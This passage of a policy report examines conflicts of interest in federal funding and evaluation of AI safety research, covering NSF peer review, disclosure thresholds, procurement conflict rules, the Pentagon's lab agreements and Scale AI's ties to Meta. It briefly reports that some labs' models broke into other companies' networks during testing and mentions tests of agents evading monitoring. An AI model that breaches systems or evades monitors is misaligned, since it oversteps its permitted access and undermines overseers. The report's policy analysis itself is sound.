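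The National Science Board (2025) also wants NSF to look for reviewers in a wider range of "employment sectors". As in most sciences, this would bring in people with useful practical knowledge, but in AI safety research many of them would be employees of frontier labs.

### Review by political appointees

On August 7, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. Under the order, senior appointees at each agency must review new funding announcements and discretionary grants to check that they fit the agency's priorities and the national interest. The appointees may take advice from peer reviewers but must use their own judgment.

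OMB's proposed grant rule of May 2026 would make review by appointees part of the Uniform Guidance. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), appointees would check, among other things, whether awards "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", and they could not routinely defer to peer reviewers.

In July, NSF proposed a new grant guide that follows the same approach. Funding recommendations would pass through senior leadership, and NSF could cut or end an award because of "changes in priorities" (Cobb, 2026, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*). The NSC Alliance (2026), which represents natural science collections, complained that the draft requires approval by an "NSF leadership official" without identifying the official. A federation of biology societies urged NSF to keep peer review as the main basis for awards and limit leadership to narrower checks such as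 legal eligibility (Neely, 2026).

Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming* notes that Congress's freeze on OMB's rewrite also covers any "substantially similar" proposal. In September, the White House was reportedly considering an order that would let appointees block medical research grants. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected in writing, and a day later the White House was reportedly backing away from the order.

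More than 100 organizations told Congress on November 5 that NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules that mirror the frozen rule, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). OMB has received at least 164,000 comments that it is supposed to answer before finishing the rule, and it will probably be sued when it does.

The freeze doesn't repeal the 2025 order. NSF was already applying the order in December 2025, when it told staff that awards for conferences and workshops still needed final approval from its chief science officer.

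There is a reasonable case for involving appointees. Peer reviewers can be too attached to their own field's habits, and voters have no way to remove them. An appointee who took the AI Action Plan seriously might push NSF to fund more interpretability research than reviewers would choose. But almost anything can count as a priority, and a company that disliked a proposed study of its model could lobby an appointee much more easily than an anonymous reviewer.

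### How well reviewers judge

All these procedures assume that experts can recognize good research in advance. In an early test, *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (Cole, Cole and Simon, 1981) reported what happened when a second set of reviewers rated 150 NSF proposals, half of which NSF had funded. The new reviewers would have reversed about a quarter of NSF's decisions, compared with half for a coin toss. Cole, Cole and Simon estimated that whether a proposal was funded depended about equally on its quality and on which reviewers read it.

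Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, found even less agreement. They recruited 43 experienced reviewers, formed four mock panels and gave them 25 real cancer research applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different applications. Reviewers who listed more weaknesses gave worse scores, but they didn't agree on how many weaknesses an application had or how much each one mattered.

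This result is easy to overstate because NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, 16 of them at the first attempt, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other. Reviewers who disagree about strong proposals may still agree that a weak one should be rejected. Pier and colleagues also used the scores from before the panels met. Discussion can correct a reviewer's misreading, though it can also lead a panel to follow its most confident member.

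Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, examined more than 130,000 projects that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. Among these, a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications and 14 percent fewer related patents. The pattern held after they accounted for each scientist's earlier publications, grants and institution, so the reviewers weren't just rewarding famous people.

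Li and Agha couldn't observe what the rejected applicants would have achieved. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, reanalyzed the data for projects that scored in the top fifth and found that the scores were poor predictors of which would be most productive. Together, these studies suggest that reviewers can separate strong proposals from weak ones but can't rank the strong ones reliably. NSF's first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems competition funded 11 projects, and the eleventh-ranked proposal was probably not clearly better than the twelfth.

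Near the funding line, where proposals are about equally good, a small bias from a conflict of interest can decide the outcome, and nobody will be able to detect the bias from the result. Citations are also a poor measure of success in safety research. A paper that gives developers a useful new training method will probably attract more citations than one showing that a popular monitor doesn't work.

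### Who may not review

NSF asks reviewers to report their ties to the applicants and the applicants' institution. The list appears in the grant guide under the heading "Potentially Disqualifying Conflicts of Interest", which NSF attaches as an exhibit. It includes:

- a job at the institution, or discussions about one
- ownership of its securities, or a seat on its governing board
- an honorarium or award from it in the last 12 months
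- a family or business relationship with an applicant
- having been an applicant's thesis adviser or student, however long ago
- working or writing with an applicant in the last 48 months, or editing with one in the last 24

NSF treats a spouse's interests as the reviewer's own. NSF staff use their judgment to decide how to handle a potential conflict. A panelist who has a conflict with a proposal usually leaves the room while the panel discusses it, but takes part in the rest of the review.

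These rules work better when applicants mainly compete with one another than when a study could embarrass a company that hasn't applied for funding. If the deception group plans to test Google's model, a Google researcher who has never met the applicants has none of the listed ties. NSF also asks about any other relationship that might affect a reviewer's judgment or appear to. A careful program officer would exclude her on that ground, but a hurried one might accept her because of her expertise.

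### A field of twenty reviewers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 people in the country know enough about interpretability to judge a technical proposal on it. Seven work at frontier labs, and six others receive money, equity or computing credits from one. Four more have no financial tie but have recently written papers with lab staff. The remaining three have no connection to the labs.

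NSF receives 30 proposals and wants three reviews of each. Two of the 20 specialists, one with lab funding and one with no lab connection, have applied for the money themselves, so neither can review. Half of the other 18 decline, and the rest will each read ten proposals. NSF fills the gaps with good computer scientists from other subfields who have no ties to labs.

Suppose also that every proposal has a serious flaw, such as a deception detector that also responds to fiction. A specialist notices the flaw 60 percent of the time and a generalist 20 percent, and each reviewer's chance of noticing it is independent of the others'.

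| Who is excluded | Specialists available | Specialists who agree | Specialist reviews per proposal | Chance that someone notices the flaw | Proposals where most reviewers have a lab job or lab money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants only | 18 | 9 | 3 | 94% | 75% |
| Also people with a lab job or lab money | 6 | 3 | 1 | 74% | None |
| Also recent coauthors of lab staff | 2 | 1 | 1 for every 3 proposals | 57% | None |

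Under the loosest rule, reviewers miss very little, but on three out of four proposals, most reviewers depend on a frontier lab. Excluding people with lab jobs or lab money removes that dependence but raises the share that reviewers miss by 20 percentage points. Excluding coauthors too raises it by another 17 points for much less benefit, because someone who wrote a paper with a lab employee three years ago has far less at stake than someone who owns the lab's stock.

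The result depends heavily on how much better specialists are than generalists at noticing the flaw. If generalists noticed it 40 percent of the time, panels under the two stricter rules would catch it in 86 and 81 percent of cases, and requiring independence would reduce detection fairly little. NSF could measure the difference by planting flaws in mock proposals and counting how many specialists and generalists find them.

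Evidence from NIH panels suggests that a reviewer's expertise can justify accepting some bias. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) identified reviewers who had cited an applicant's work and found that they judged proposals in their own area more accurately but were also more inclined to favor them. The gain in accuracy slightly outweighed the harm from bias. However, the bias Li measured was mostly scientists' fondness for their own subject. Her result gives little reason to accept a financial interest, such as a reviewer owning stock that would lose value if the research succeeded.

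An agency can also consult specialists who have conflicts of interest without letting them score proposals. A researcher at a frontier AI company could answer a written question, such as whether a proposed experiment is possible on a model of a certain size, and the independent reviewers could decide how much weight to give the answer.

### What funded researchers must disclose

Reviewers report their conflicts to the agency, but researchers who receive grants report theirs mainly to their employers. The Public Health Service (PHS), which includes NIH, has stricter rules than NSF. The Department of Energy, which is more likely than NIH to fund AI safety research, adopted an interim policy in 2021 that largely follows the PHS approach.

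| | NSF | Public Health Service |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from a company | More than $10,000 in 12 months | More than $5,000 in 12 months |
| Stock in a publicly traded company | More than $10,000, or more than 5 percent of the company | More than $5,000, counting recent pay and stock together |
| Stock in a private company | The same as for a public company | Any amount |
| What the agency learns | Only conflicts that the university can't manage | Every conflict that the university identifies |
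| What the public can learn | No requirement | Conflicts of senior researchers, on a website or on request |

The NSF and PHS rules both count the interests of a spouse and dependent children. NSF made many revisions in December 2025 but did not change its thresholds. The PHS rules apply to companies that receive PHS grants as well as to universities, so small firms have to write policies too. One example is Rendever's *FCOI Policy*, which uses the $5,000 threshold.

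After a researcher discloses an interest, the university decides whether it could directly and significantly affect how she designs, conducts or reports the work. If so, the university has to reduce or manage the conflict. It might require her to sell stock, let an independent colleague analyze the data, or disclose the interest in her papers. At CSUB (2024), the California State University campus in Bakersfield, staff collect the disclosure forms before the proposal goes out, and an administrator reviews any declared conflict. These administrators know the researcher and the rules, but they work for a university that wants the grant.

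Three invented professors show what this system catches. Each has an NSF grant to study whether a commercial model conceals its mistakes.

The first researcher used to work for the model's developer and still holds $80,000 of its stock. That is well above NSF's threshold, so she has to disclose it, and the university should probably make her sell it or keep her away from the analysis. If she held only $4,000 of stock in a private lab, NSF's rules wouldn't require her to disclose it. The PHS rules would, which is sensible because private stock has no public price, and a stake that looks trivial today could be worth far more after the company goes public.

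The second professor owns no stock, but the developer gives his group $50,000 a year in free model credits. If the credits go to the university for research, they are probably not a personal financial interest. NSF might still see them, because applicants must describe outside resources they plan to use on a project, but it asks for that description mainly to judge whether the project is feasible. The professor can't run his experiments without the credits, and the developer can choose not to renew them. This may give the company more influence over his work than $80,000 of stock would, yet the financial thresholds hardly apply to such credits.

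The third researcher works one day a week at the developer for $60,000 a year. She has to disclose the pay to her university and list the position in her NSF application. Her contract with the developer may be the harder problem, because it could let the company read her papers before publication or forbid her to mention what she learns there. She might find a failure in the model through her university work and be unable to publish it without revealing something confidential. The university should read the contract before it accepts the grant, because a disclosure form that records only her pay would not show these restrictions.

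### Officials with a stake

A criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a grant or contract, if they know it would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, or an organization where the official works or serves as a director count as the official's own. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the official broke the law willfully.

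The law also applies to an official who is negotiating for a job, which matters a great deal at DARPA, where program managers soon need another job. A manager who starts discussing a position with a frontier lab in her final year must immediately stop handling that lab's proposals. But the law doesn't apply if she favored the lab the year before, while only hoping for an offer.

An official can own up to $15,000 of a publicly traded company's stock and still work on its contract, and can own any amount of a diversified mutual fund. The stock exemption doesn't cover private companies, so an official with $500 of stock in a private AI lab would need a waiver to work on a contract with that lab. An official who used to work at such a lab may find the stock hard to sell, since private companies often restrict sales.

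A person who doesn't want to sell a conflicting investment can step aside from the matter or ask for a waiver. The official responsible for her appointment can grant one in writing after finding that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would likely affect her work. For outside experts on advisory committees, another test is whether the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict. Members of the public can ask for copies of waivers.

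The best-known recent case in AI is that of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He was one of three officials who signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan. The White House gave him conflict-of-interest waivers for both subjects. The New York Times (2025), in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, counted 708 technology investments he had kept, at least 449 of them in companies tied to AI. His public filings didn't show what the remaining stakes were worth or when he had sold the others. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that claims of a conflict were false.

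Sacks was a policy adviser and didn't award research grants, but his case shows how much a waiver depends on the judgment of the person who grants it. Outsiders can read the conclusion that the interests are too small to matter, but they can't check it without knowing how much those interests are worth.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and nonprofits can lend staff to federal agencies for two years, which the agency can extend to four. NSF has long borrowed professors this way to serve as program officers, and many of them stay on their university's payroll. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute applies to them, and they can't handle their university's proposals because it is still their employer. The arrangement gives NSF program officers who are familiar with current research, but they know they will soon be applying to their former NSF colleagues for grants.

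Frontier labs can't lend staff under that act because they are for-profit companies. However, companies can join a separate Defense Department exchange program, and their employees can serve in the military reserves. In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time reserve officers to advise it. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who both kept their company jobs.

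The Defense Department made its agreement with OpenAI the following month. There is no sign that Weil was involved, and section 208 would have barred him from taking part. But the statute covers only particular matters, which usually don't include general advice. A reserve officer from a frontier lab could probably legally advise the Army to rely more on language models.

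## Organizational conflicts of interest

Peer reviewers and officials handle conflicts of interest individually, by disclosing their interests or stepping aside. A company can also have a conflict, even when none of its employees has a personal stake, because its advice on one job can help or hurt its business elsewhere. Procurement officials call this an organizational conflict of interest (OCI). The rules for OCIs apply mainly to procurement contracts, but much of the government's closest work with frontier labs uses other kinds of agreements.

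### A consultant and its sister company

The standard way of classifying these conflicts comes from a dispute over health insurance. In the early 1990s, the Pentagon office that ran health coverage for military families wanted a company to manage care in California and Hawaii under a contract worth more than $2.5 billion. A consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, helped the office write the solicitation and evaluate the bidders' costs. One bidder, QualMed, planned to pay Value Behavioral Health about $183 million to manage mental health care. Value Health was the parent company of both Lewin-VHI and Value Behavioral Health.

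The office's scoring formula put another bidder, Foundation, ahead of QualMed by less than 0.2 percent. Officials treated this as a tie and chose QualMed, relying heavily on Lewin-VHI's judgment. Foundation and a third bidder, Aetna, protested. GAO ruled for them in *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995), usually called the Aetna decision.

GAO had no evidence that anyone at Lewin-VHI leaked information or favored the sister company. Value Health had promised to keep the two staffs apart, and the consultants' pay was not explicitly tied to the result. GAO still found a serious conflict because the relevant interest was that of the company and its affiliates, regardless of what individual consultants stood to gain. It explained that separating the staffs can prevent leaks but is "virtually irrelevant" to concerns about a firm's objectivity.

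GAO also faulted the office for letting the conflicted firms describe their own conflict. Value Health's lawyer drafted a plan that gave no dollar value for the subcontract and did not mention that the two companies shared three of their four directors. Officials approved it without checking. Two years earlier, when the same consultants had a much smaller conflict, officials had promised to review their work closely and to hide bidders' names from them where feasible. GAO found no sign that officials had done either.

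Once the facts establish a significant conflict, GAO presumes it caused harm unless the agency resolved it, so a competitor doesn't have to prove bias. GAO recommended that the office end QualMed's contract and hire Foundation. A similar presumption would be useful in AI safety research, because an outsider could rarely prove that a lab had deliberately chosen easy tests for a model.

### The three kinds

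GAO's decision divides organizational conflicts into impaired objectivity, biased ground rules and unequal access to information.

A firm has impaired objectivity when its other interests could keep it from giving impartial advice. If an agency asks a frontier lab whether the lab's own model is safe enough to process veterans' benefit claims, a "yes" may win the lab a large sale. The lab would also have a conflict if it assessed a rival's model, though it would probably be biased toward a "no". The traditional procurement rule covers both cases by forbidding a contractor to evaluate its own offers or a competitor's without proper safeguards.

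Biased ground rules arise when a firm working for the government shapes the terms of a later competition. For example, an agency might hire a lab to help write a test of whether AI agents evade monitoring, then require every vendor's agent to pass it. The lab's own agents keep long logs of their reasoning, so it suggests scoring agents on their logs. The suggestion could be sincere, but rivals whose agents keep shorter logs would still lose points for something that may have little to do with safety. GAO treats the conflict the same whether or not the firm meant to skew the competition.

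A firm has unequal access to information when its government work gives it nonpublic information that could help it win a later contract. A lab that runs an agency's testing platform might see how rivals' unreleased models perform, or read the agency's plans for next year's purchases. Even if its testing is unbiased, the lab could use what it learned to write a better bid.

A single job can create all of these conflicts. A lab that helps write the monitoring test might also run it on rivals' agents and then bid against those rivals.

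A company that has done similar work for the government usually understands the next job better than a newcomer, but this expertise alone isn't a conflict of interest, and procurement officials treat the "natural advantage" as fair. Fair and unfair advantages are hard to separate with frontier labs, which learn a great deal about an agency just by supplying its chatbot.

### The rules in force

For decades, the rules on organizational conflicts were in subpart 9.5 of the FAR. A contracting officer had to look for potential conflicts early and then avoid, neutralize or mitigate the significant ones before making an award. Subpart 9.5 gave officers principles and examples but no standard contract clauses, so agencies wrote their own.

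Congress tried to improve how agencies handle these conflicts with the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, signed on December 27, 2022. The act directs the officials who maintain the FAR to define the three kinds of conflict, give examples and supply standard clauses that agencies can adapt. It singles out consulting firms whose employees advise a regulator while also working for a company that the regulator oversees. An AI consultancy whose staff advised both a federal regulator and a lab under that regulator's authority would be a close parallel.

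*Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), published on January 15, 2025, by the Defense Department, GSA and NASA, proposed rules to carry out the act. Bidders would have to disclose relevant facts about potential conflicts, describe how they would address those conflicts and report any new ones during the work. The rules would exempt purchases below the simplified acquisition threshold and purchases of commercial products, but would cover commercial services, including a lab's paid advice or testing. An ordinary software license could be exempt because software usually counts as a product.

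These rules don't appear to have become final. The administration began rewriting the whole FAR a few months later, and according to the law firms Schwabe and Crowell & Moring, the rewrite left the January proposals for a separate rulemaking. This is the government's second failed or stalled attempt at new conflict rules, after a 2011 proposal that it withdrew ten years later.

Contracting officers therefore still follow the older approach, as worded in their agency's deviation from the published FAR. That wording may soon change again, because the September 2026 proposals cover Part 9, which contains subpart 9.5. GAO still applies its three categories. In November 2025 it upheld a protest by the accounting firm Castro & Company over a $1.8 million Federal Election Commission contract, according to Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests*.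 GAO found that the commission hadn't properly investigated or documented whether the winner's objectivity might be impaired. GAO will therefore enforce these rules even for a contract far smaller than the one in the Aetna case.

### Avoiding, reducing and accepting conflicts

Agencies can avoid a conflict by designing the work differently. An agency that asks a lab for an overall opinion of a model's safety has to trust the lab's judgment. Asking how many of 500 fixed prompts got past the model's refusals leaves less room for bias, though whoever chooses the prompts could still introduce some. The agency can also get advice from several firms or disqualify a firm that has a conflict.

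When it can't avoid a conflict, an agency may be able to mitigate it. The right method depends on the kind of conflict.

| Conflict | What usually helps | What usually doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired objectivity | An independent organization makes the judgment | A firewall between employees of the same company |
| Biased ground rules | The firm stays out of the later competition, or the agency takes advice from several firms with different interests | A firewall set up after the firm has shaped the requirement |
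| Unequal access to information | A firewall, or the same information for every bidder | Replacing the evaluators after the information has spread |

A firewall is a set of barriers, such as separate staff, locked files and nondisclosure agreements, that keeps information in one part of a company from reaching another. It would suit a lab that sees rivals' test results, provided the people who see them don't train the lab's own models or write its bids. This could be difficult because a lab may have only a few dozen people who understand the results, and it will want them to improve its next model.

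Recusal means that a firm stays out of the part of the work where it has a conflict. A lab helping an agency test ten models could leave its own model to someone else. But a harsh report on a competitor can help the lab as much as a favorable report on itself, so it should probably stay out of judging its direct competitors too, which might leave it very little to do.

An independent subcontractor can do the conflicted work, but if the lab is the prime contractor, it chooses the subcontractor, pays it and may edit its report. The agency should therefore approve the choice and receive the findings directly. In the Aetna case, a second consultant scored some of the mental health proposals because of the conflict. Lewin-VHI's staff then challenged those scores at meetings in their own offices, and some of the scores changed.

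Barring a firm from later work is the usual remedy for biased ground rules, but it has serious drawbacks when there are few suppliers. An agency that excluded a frontier lab from a chatbot competition would lose one of perhaps five serious bidders, and most labs would refuse to advise on those terms. The former subpart 9.5 also had generous exceptions, and a frontier lab could often claim at least one of them. A firm that helped write a statement of work could still compete if it was the only source, if it had taken part in developing the system, or if more than one contractor had helped write the statement.

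An agency can also waive the rules if its head, or an official no lower than the head of the contracting activity, decides in writing that applying them wouldn't be in the government's interest.

The January 2025 proposal would add an easier way to handle impaired objectivity. A contracting officer could accept the risk of biased advice if the risk was manageable and the expected benefit outweighed it. An officer would want this option when hiring a frontier lab, because nobody else knows as much about the lab's models. But the lab also has the strongest reason to slant its advice, and the officer may depend on the lab to explain how large the risk is.

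### Where the rules stop

Organizational conflict rules are much weaker outside procurement contracts. Under an other transaction (OT), an agency that wants a lab to disclose conflicts or set up a firewall has to negotiate for it. If the agency later held an ordinary competition, the contracting officer would have to consider what the lab had learned or influenced under the OT, because the FAR's definition of a conflict covers a firm's "other activities or relationships" generally. But a successful prototype can lead straight to a production award with no new competition, so that review may never happen.

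The Uniform Guidance mentions organizational conflicts only in its rules for what grant recipients buy. Under section 200.318, a recipient with a parent company, affiliate or subsidiary outside government must keep written standards for purchases that involve those organizations. Section 200.319 bars contractors from competing for a purchase if they drafted its specifications.

A nonprofit with a federal grant to build a public benchmark might hire a lab to write the specifications for its testing platform. Section 200.319 would then prevent the lab from bidding to supply the platform. But if the same lab provided half the nonprofit's budget and the nonprofit then tested the lab's models, neither section would apply, because the nonprofit wouldn't be buying anything. The sections also wouldn't cover a lab's work under a grant to study its own model.

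The Uniform Guidance requires agencies to have conflict-of-interest policies for their awards and recipients to disclose potential conflicts, but agencies decide what their policies cover. The NSF and Public Health Service rules on financial conflicts cover individual researchers and their families. They don't cover a university's own investments, although a university that owned $50 million of an AI lab's stock would have a much larger financial interest in a study of that lab's model than most of its professors could.

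The standards of conduct required for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) cover only agency employees, and Congress did not create an equivalent of FAR subpart 9.5 for the outside partner. The agency can write conflict-of-interest terms into the agreement, but if it forgets, it might never be told, because there is no competition for a losing bidder to protest.

### The Pentagon's agreements with four labs

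In July 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototype AI tools for uses including combat, intelligence and logistics. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office manages the work. Little was public about the terms until The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes those records.

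The Intercept's account doesn't explain how the department chose the four companies or whether it considered others. By law, the department had to use competitive procedures as far as practicable for prototype OTs. The identical ceilings and shared contract language suggest but don't establish that it offered the leading labs a common package. The companies' proposals might show more, but the department can probably withhold them for five years.

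Most of the work is ordinary development of military tools. The parts closest to AI safety research are in the advice the labs agreed to give. The table lists the main terms and the conflict each could create.

| Term | Which labs | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the risks of coming models and imagine possible threats | All four | Impaired objectivity |
| Give feedback on the department's strategy for adopting frontier AI | All four | Biased ground rules and impaired objectivity |
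| Receive sensitive information, which may include test datasets, mission briefings and plans for adopting AI | All four | Unequal access to information |
| Brief officials on how adversaries use AI | Google | Impaired objectivity |
| Teach seminars on responsible use of AI | Google | Impaired objectivity, though probably slight |
| Place engineers with military units to help them use the lab's system | OpenAI, under a February 2026 amendment | Unequal access to information |

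Risk forecasting is a clear case of impaired objectivity. A lab could play down a danger that might delay the sale of its next model. It could also exaggerate a danger, because a frightening forecast about adversaries' AI gives the government a good reason to buy more of the lab's own AI. An official who suspects bias therefore can't correct for it by assuming the true risk is always higher than the forecast.

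The strategic advice is harder to classify. In a typical case of biased ground rules, a firm writes the specifications for one contract. A strategy covers hundreds of later purchases and may determine none of them directly, though its influence could still be large. If the department's strategy calls for general-purpose models to do most of its analysis, companies that sell smaller, specialized models may find no demand for them. In early 2026, the department agreed with Google, OpenAI and xAI to put their tools on classified networks. The Intercept doesn't report that the labs' strategic advice led to these deals, and the department may well have wanted them anyway.

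Asking four rival AI companies for advice is a partial safeguard, since each will readily point out when another is promoting its own product. But all four gain if the department spends more on frontier AI, so they have little reason to question whether it should. The department would learn more about that question from someone who doesn't sell these models.

The information the labs receive also puts a fifth company at a disadvantage. A lab can't build a useful tool for military planners without knowing how they work, and much of what it learns is natural advantage. Access to the test datasets is different, because if the department later uses the same questions to compare vendors, the four labs may already have seen or even trained on them. The department could avoid this fairly cheaply by writing new questions for each competition. Engineers who work alongside military units will also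 notice needs that no document records, so a competitor would have trouble catching up even if the department gave it every briefing paper.

The Intercept also found that later versions of the contracts added work, but the government redacted the descriptions of it. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has a section on "System Oversight", also fully redacted, and the released Google and xAI documents don't have one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the department negotiated any protection against conflicts of interest. If these had been procurement contracts, a contracting officer would have had to check each term for conflicts before signing, and a competitor could have protested if the officer hadn't.

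### Who should forecast the risks

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She wants the government to rely on independent assessments. In her view, the labs' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and emphasized risks that serve the labs, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She also questioned whether these companies are fit to design safeguards, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

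According to the contracts, the department asked the labs anyway because it wanted to avoid "strategic surprise" from models that would soon come out, and because frontier labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what is coming. Much of this is true, since a lab may test a model for months before release, and during that time outsiders know only what the lab tells them. A military planner who waited for a published independent study could find that an adversary already had a similar model.

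Khlaaf's criticism of the forecasts is less convincing than her point about who should judge them. Many academics with no stake in a lab also worry about an AI arms race or threats to human existence, so a forecast that mentions these isn't necessarily self-serving. The companies themselves disclosed the break-ins, which supports the claim in the contracts that developers have information the department needs.

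She had made a related argument soon after the awards, in a DefenseScoop interview that the AI Now Institute excerpted. She said independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that proper testing usually takes much longer than these four contracts allowed. The department had also just halved its office for operational testing. She pointed to xAI's chatbot Grok, which had praised Hitler after the company changed its instructions, as proof that a developer can steer a model toward a particular view. That incident is good evidence that the department needs its own tests, but it doesn't show whether xAI's forecasts would be honest.

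The two positions are largely compatible, since the contracts' argument shows that a lab should supply facts and Khlaaf's shows that it shouldn't decide what they mean. The department could ask for the test results behind each forecast and give them to an independent team. It could also record each lab's forecasts and check them a year later to see whether the lab tends to exaggerate or reassure.

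Anthropic, Google and xAI didn't comment on the contracts. OpenAI told The Intercept that it supports legitimate national security work and that its agreement forbids uses such as mass domestic surveillance. The statement, as quoted, doesn't address the conflict of interest in risk forecasting.

### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI seemed to offer the outside judgment that Khlaaf wants. In February 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (later CAISI, now CAISSI) chose the company as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two would develop tests together. Scale AI said in its announcement that developers of any size could have it test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute.

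Scale already sold training data to the developers whose models it would evaluate, and it claimed to serve every leading language model. A company that evaluates a customer's model and sells data to fix its weaknesses has an interest in finding them, but it also has an interest in not embarrassing a customer that pays well.

The conflict grew four months later, on June 12, 2025, when Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on advanced AI at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. Meta develops its own frontier models, so a frontier lab was now the largest outside investor in the institute's evaluator.

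Scale replied that it would remain independent. Meta's shares in Scale carry no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Jason Droege, Scale's interim chief executive, said in July 2025 that Meta would be a customer like any other, with no "preferential access", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

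Some of Scale's customers weren't reassured. Google ended a partnership worth $200 million a year over concerns about sharing strategic information with a company tied to Meta, according to R&D World. OpenAI also phased out its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*), though it had begun to do so before the deal. Google's departure is better evidence because Google gave up an established supplier. The departure doesn't show that Scale misused anything, only that a large competitor thought the risk of unequal access to information was serious.

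The partnership with the government continued. In *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (May 2026), Scale argued that Washington depends too heavily on developers to assess their own systems and should use third-party evaluators instead. This is close to Khlaaf's view. The article doesn't mention that Meta, itself a developer, owns nearly half of Scale, or describe any special arrangement for testing Meta's models. The DualChem test, released in October, was Scale's first benchmark with the center.

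Scale's objectivity is the main concern. The Aetna decision treats a firm and its affiliates as one, but it dealt with two companies wholly owned by the same parent. Companies usually count as affiliates when one controls the other or a third party controls both, and Meta could argue that its non-voting minority stake doesn't give it control. Even without control, a conflict can arise from any relationship that might impair a firm's impartiality. A contracting officer would find it hard to ignore Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale and the Scale director who works for Meta.

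Leaving Meta's models to another evaluator would reduce Scale's conflict but not remove it, because Meta would also benefit if Scale made Google's or OpenAI's models look more dangerous than they are. A better remedy would be for Scale to help write the questions while government staff or a second evaluator ran the tests and checked the scores.

Scale's work also creates a risk of biased ground rules, because the company helps design tests that may be used on Meta's models. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject, which reduced this risk, and experts reviewed DualChem's questions. It is fairly easy to check whether a model gave the right answer, but a small bias would be much harder to see in judgments about whether it should have answered at all, because those depend on how dangerous the evaluator considers the question.

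Scale also knows the secret test questions, and it sells training data to Meta, whose models could score better after training on similar questions. A firewall between Scale's evaluation lab and its data business would suit this problem well. It would have to cover Wang too, since directors can usually ask to see much of a company's work.

There is no public evidence that Scale has treated Meta's models leniently, and its scientists may be honest, as GAO assumed Lewin-VHI's consultants were. Under a procurement contract, the agency would still have had to examine the conflict. But FedScoop reports that the partnership is a CRADA, so subpart 9.5 doesn't apply and no competitor has an award to protest. The center could have asked for new safeguards after Meta's investment, and could still do so.

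The Defense Department also has reason to examine Scale's relationship with Meta. In May 2026, the department's AI office gave Scale a $500 million contract to analyze data and support military decisions, five times the value of a contract from the previous September (Gokmen, 2026, *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*). The same office manages the four labs' agreements. If it asked Scale to compare models it was considering buying, Meta's could be among them.

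Meta may also have had less reason than its rivals to deal directly with the government's testers. In June 2026, the government was reportedly urging Meta to submit its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). Under the arrangement Scale announced in 2025, Meta could instead have Scale test a model and then decide whether to share the results with the government.

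## AI Forge: university research on questions framed with frontier companies

AI Forge, a program that DARPA and NSF run with CAISI, gives frontier companies a say in research that universities carry out. The companies helped choose the questions and may supply models and computing power. The program follows the AI Action Plan's call for work on interpretability, control and robustness.

### The January workshop

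In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, NSF, NIST, and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a slide deck by the program's manager at DARPA, describes the result as a "consensus-driven technical roadmap". The roadmap, DARPA's *AI Forge*, lists 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. DARPA also drew on the Action Plan and on conversations with its authors.

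DARPA's accounts of the workshop don't name the eight companies or mention any university researchers, although universities are supposed to solve the problems. Some academics may have advised DARPA informally, but the consensus it describes is between companies and government.

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals, a software company that runs the program's online platform, has posted the second set. It has two robustness challenges instead of five and a new group called "AI Assurance". Who took part in the revision isn't public.

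DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that the military needs solutions to problems that get too little money and attention from private industry because they have no "immediate commercial payoff." If companies would have paid for the work anyway, AI Forge partly subsidizes their research.

### What the challenges ask

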